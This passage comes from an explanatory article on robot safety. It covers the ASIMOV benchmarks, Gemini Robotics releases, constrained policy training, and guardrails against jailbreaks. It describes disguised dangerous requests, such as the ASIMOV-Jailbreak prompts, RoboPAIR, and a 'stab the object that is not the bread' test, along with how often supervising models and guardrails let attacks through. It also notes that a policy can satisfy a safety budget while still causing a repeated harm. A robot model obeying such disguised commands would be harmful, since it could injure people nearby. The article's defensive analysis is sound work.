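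Scores also fell when the danger appeared in a video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Models also had to name the last moment in the video when a humanoid could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover 1.2 m.

The image test comes closest to a safety specification. The prompt gives the robot a rule about itself, for example that it can't lift anything over 20 kg, and asks it to point to the objects it may handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and mistakes about what a gripper can hold were among the most common. A model that points to nothing would never violate the rule, just as an idle robot can satisfy a safety specification by doing nothing.

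The researchers wrote 200 image-and-rule pairs, each with reasoning that lists every object, marks each as allowed or forbidden, and only then points. They trained a robotics version of Gemini on these examples and added a penalty for pointing to forbidden objects. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model in the comparison, its reasoning became about half as long, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly. This is useful because robots often have to run small, fast models, which did worse than large ones on most of the tests.

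### Gemini Robotics in 2026

These scores describe models from September 2025. Google DeepMind has since released two generations of robot models and two further ASIMOV tests.

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, has two main parts. A vision-language-action model moves the robot, and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, interprets video, plans the steps and directs the first model. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is unsure. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the reasoning model can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close.

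*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. It also reports that the model's average error in finding a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, was 0.96 seconds. If a stop command came that late, the separation distance for the robot and walker in the earlier example would rise from 1.84 m to 3.9 m. The distance formula needs an upper limit on the reaction time, which an average doesn't provide. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its human-detection stop as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

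Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026 and includes a method for reviewing the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, but doesn't give the underlying rates. If the increases are relative, the figure for people could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%, and an owner would regard those two results very differently.

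The release also came with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as harmless ones. A separate model, Gemini 4 Argon, supervised the robot's decisions. Press accounts give different results. Infobae says that Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%, whereas UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, on 1,500 prompts. The improvement is large in both accounts. If there were 1,500 prompts, about 8 dangerous requests got past Argon by Infobae's figure and 18 by UA.News'.

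A harmful request can be disguised in very few words. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes earlier tests by a group called Robocurve, in which a baguette lay next to a baby doll and the robot was told to stab the object that was not the bread. Across these tests, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of trials, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Blurred images matter more in a home than trickery does, because many kitchens will have steam and dirty lenses, while few owners will try to deceive their robot.

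### Training with a safety budget

Instead of giving the model rules to read, engineers can teach the policy to avoid harm. The damage scores of OopsieVerse and the rule monitors of SafeManip both found that policies without such training often finish a task unsafely. SafeVLA, the system that later work usually takes as its starting point, treats the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. As the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains, the policy maximises its reward subject to a separate budget for each kind of harm:

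maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cⱼ(t) ] ≤ dⱼ for j = 1, …, m

E is the average over many runs, r(t) is the task reward at step t, and cⱼ(t) measures harm of type j at that step, for example 1 if the robot breaks something and 0 otherwise. The limit on that harm is dⱼ. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The usual way to solve this is to turn each budget into a penalty whose weight changes during training. With one kind of harm, the program maximises

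average reward − λ (average cost − d)

and raises λ whenever the average cost is over budget. Suppose the budget is one breakage per 100 errands and the policy breaks something in three. The bracket is positive, so λ rises and breaking things becomes more expensive until the policy breaks less. SafeVLA's designers also wrote safety predicates and deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour, so that the policy would meet the costs often enough to learn from them.

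The survey contrasts SafeVLA's training with adding penalties afterwards, because SafeVLA combines task and safety in a single objective. *VLSA* (2025) argues that SafeVLA makes safety a soft objective. The two descriptions concern different stages. The budget is a strict mathematical limit, but it applies to an average, and training enforces it with penalties. If one errand in 100 passes the child's card house, a policy can knock it over on every such errand and stay within the budget, provided it breaks nothing else. After training, λ is no longer used, and nothing in the robot checks the budget.

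*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports that penalties also tend to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method borrows from the reachability filter used earlier for the open bag of sweets. A trained *safety critic* estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. Training rewards only task progress in states where it can, but switches to rewarding only a return to safety near the limit of those states. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by grading images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label each step by hand.

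Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. Improving safety in training therefore need not reduce success. The meaning of the safety cost depends on the rubric and on the model that applied it.

Training of this kind requires a robot to make mistakes, and breaking real vases is expensive. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the robot make these mistakes in a learned world model instead. The policy proposes an action, the world model generates the video frames that would follow, and the program estimates task progress from the frames and collision risk from the model's internal state. As the example of the car in the slippery zone showed, a policy can only learn to avoid the accidents that its world model predicts.

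### Guardrails that write their own checks

A *guardrail* is a separate program that examines a robot's plan or next action before the robot carries it out. The designers of *RoboSafe* (2025) assume that the user can't change the model that runs the robot, so their guardrail only watches what goes in and out. It checks each action in two directions:

- **Backwards.** A vision-language model reads a short record of what the robot has done and extracts conditions about order and time, such as that a stove the robot turned on must be off before it leaves.
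- **Forwards.** The model looks at the current camera image, recalls similar dangerous cases from a longer memory, and works out whether the next action is risky here.

The model writes both checks as short pieces of Python, and the computer runs them. If a check fails, the guardrail blocks the action or makes the robot plan again.

The code that a model writes for RoboSafe gives a definite answer, as a temporal-logic monitor does, but no person reads it before it runs. In the system that translated the rule about pie and fish, an expert could correct the formula before the robot started. RoboSafe omits this review to handle rules that nobody thought of in advance.

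Results for guardrails vary with the test. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites a reduction in unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% for RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots controlled by language models. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reran RoboGuard's own benchmark of 70 cases with a small Gemini model in every system:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
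|---|---|---|
| One model judges the plan | 2.9% | 85.7% |
| RoboGuard | 10.0% | 72.9% |
| SafePlan | 7.1% | 91.4% |
| RuleGraph, the paper's own method | 0% | 100% |

RoboGuard let through more attacks than a single model prompted for a safety judgment, and it also completed fewer tasks, so much of its earlier success may have come from the model inside it. None of the 70 attacks on RuleGraph succeeded, but with so few cases the true success rate could still be about 4%. RuleGraph also refused none of 40 harmless instructions, so it did not get its score by refusing everything. RoboGuard checks plans only before the robot moves, so it would approve a sensible plan to carry a glass but could not respond if the glass slipped.

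### A hundred mistakes a day

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) use this calculation in *What “Safe Robot” Means* to show why an impressive success rate may be far too low for a hospital. To make only one mistake a day, the robot would need to act as intended 99.99% of the time.

Most mistakes are harmless, such as a cup set down slightly off-centre. But the number of robots is growing, and the same essay cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026. If each made 100 mistakes a day and one mistake in 100,000 injured someone, 82 people would be hurt every day. The injury rate is invented for this example, and nobody has measured it in homes. Benchmarks like ASIMOV can't measure it because they score answers to questions, not movements.

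### Whether the safeguard should be separate

A trained policy's occasional mistakes are the main reason for wanting a safeguard outside the policy. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and a separate check misses one dangerous movement in 100. If the policy and the check fail independently, one dangerous movement would get through every ten days on average. If both rely on the same blurred image, they may fail together, and up to ten a day could get through.

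A separate safeguard also stays useful when a company retrains the policy. Old test results are no longer good evidence about the new network, but a filter that limits speed near people works the same way with it. A separate safeguard is also harder to trick. Sermanet and colleagues tested this with seven driving scenes from RoboPAIR, an earlier attack that had tricked models into dangerous commands. They gave each command to a second model that had not seen the deceptive conversation. Without a constitution, it caught five of the seven. It caught all seven once the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and stressed that the scene was real. Every command in the test was dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have caught all seven. The researchers propose an independent "safety brain" for future robots but did not build one, and they say that their constitutions are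 not meant for uses that need safety guarantees.

The best argument for building safety into the policy is that a filter can only block actions, and by the time it does, the robot may already be in the narrow gap with its arms full. A trained policy can choose the wider route from the start. In simulation, the shield on the small verified network described earlier made the robot safer but less successful. ShieldVLA, by contrast, was both safer and more successful than SafeVLA.

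A robot can have both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. If collision avoidance runs only when the model calls it, it won't run when the model overlooks a child. A filter that checks every command avoids this problem.

### Whether proofs about a home are possible

A separate safeguard can still be unproven. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are attainable. A proof about symbols applies to a kitchen only if the symbols match the kitchen, which someone has to check by measurement. Nobody will measure the friction of a wet floor or inspect a jar for hairline cracks before every errand, so the error rate ε in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ has to come from testing.

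This is a serious objection to any claim that a household robot is provably safe, but it has less force against narrower claims. The proof of passive safety, for example, depends on only a few assumptions, which engineers can test separately.

Perception has no formula to prove, because nobody can write down which pixels make up a child. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry argue in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that an engineer can specify the whole system instead. In their example, a car with automatic emergency braking must keep a minimum distance from any object in its way, and the engineer works back from that rule to the requirements for the camera system.

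In the kitchen, the same method turns the separation formula into a requirement that the sensors report anything that could be part of a person no later than 0.1 s after it comes within 1.84 m. The detector may mistake a child for a dog, or a dog for a chair, as long as it reports the object and the robot treats everything reported as able to walk. Engineers can test this requirement with ordinary measuring equipment.

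The method works because a person's distance from the robot is a physical quantity that someone can check without relying on a network. It works less well for the second kitchen rule, because testing the whole robot requires deciding whether a chipped cup or a sliced banana counts as broken, which is the same judgment the robot has to make.
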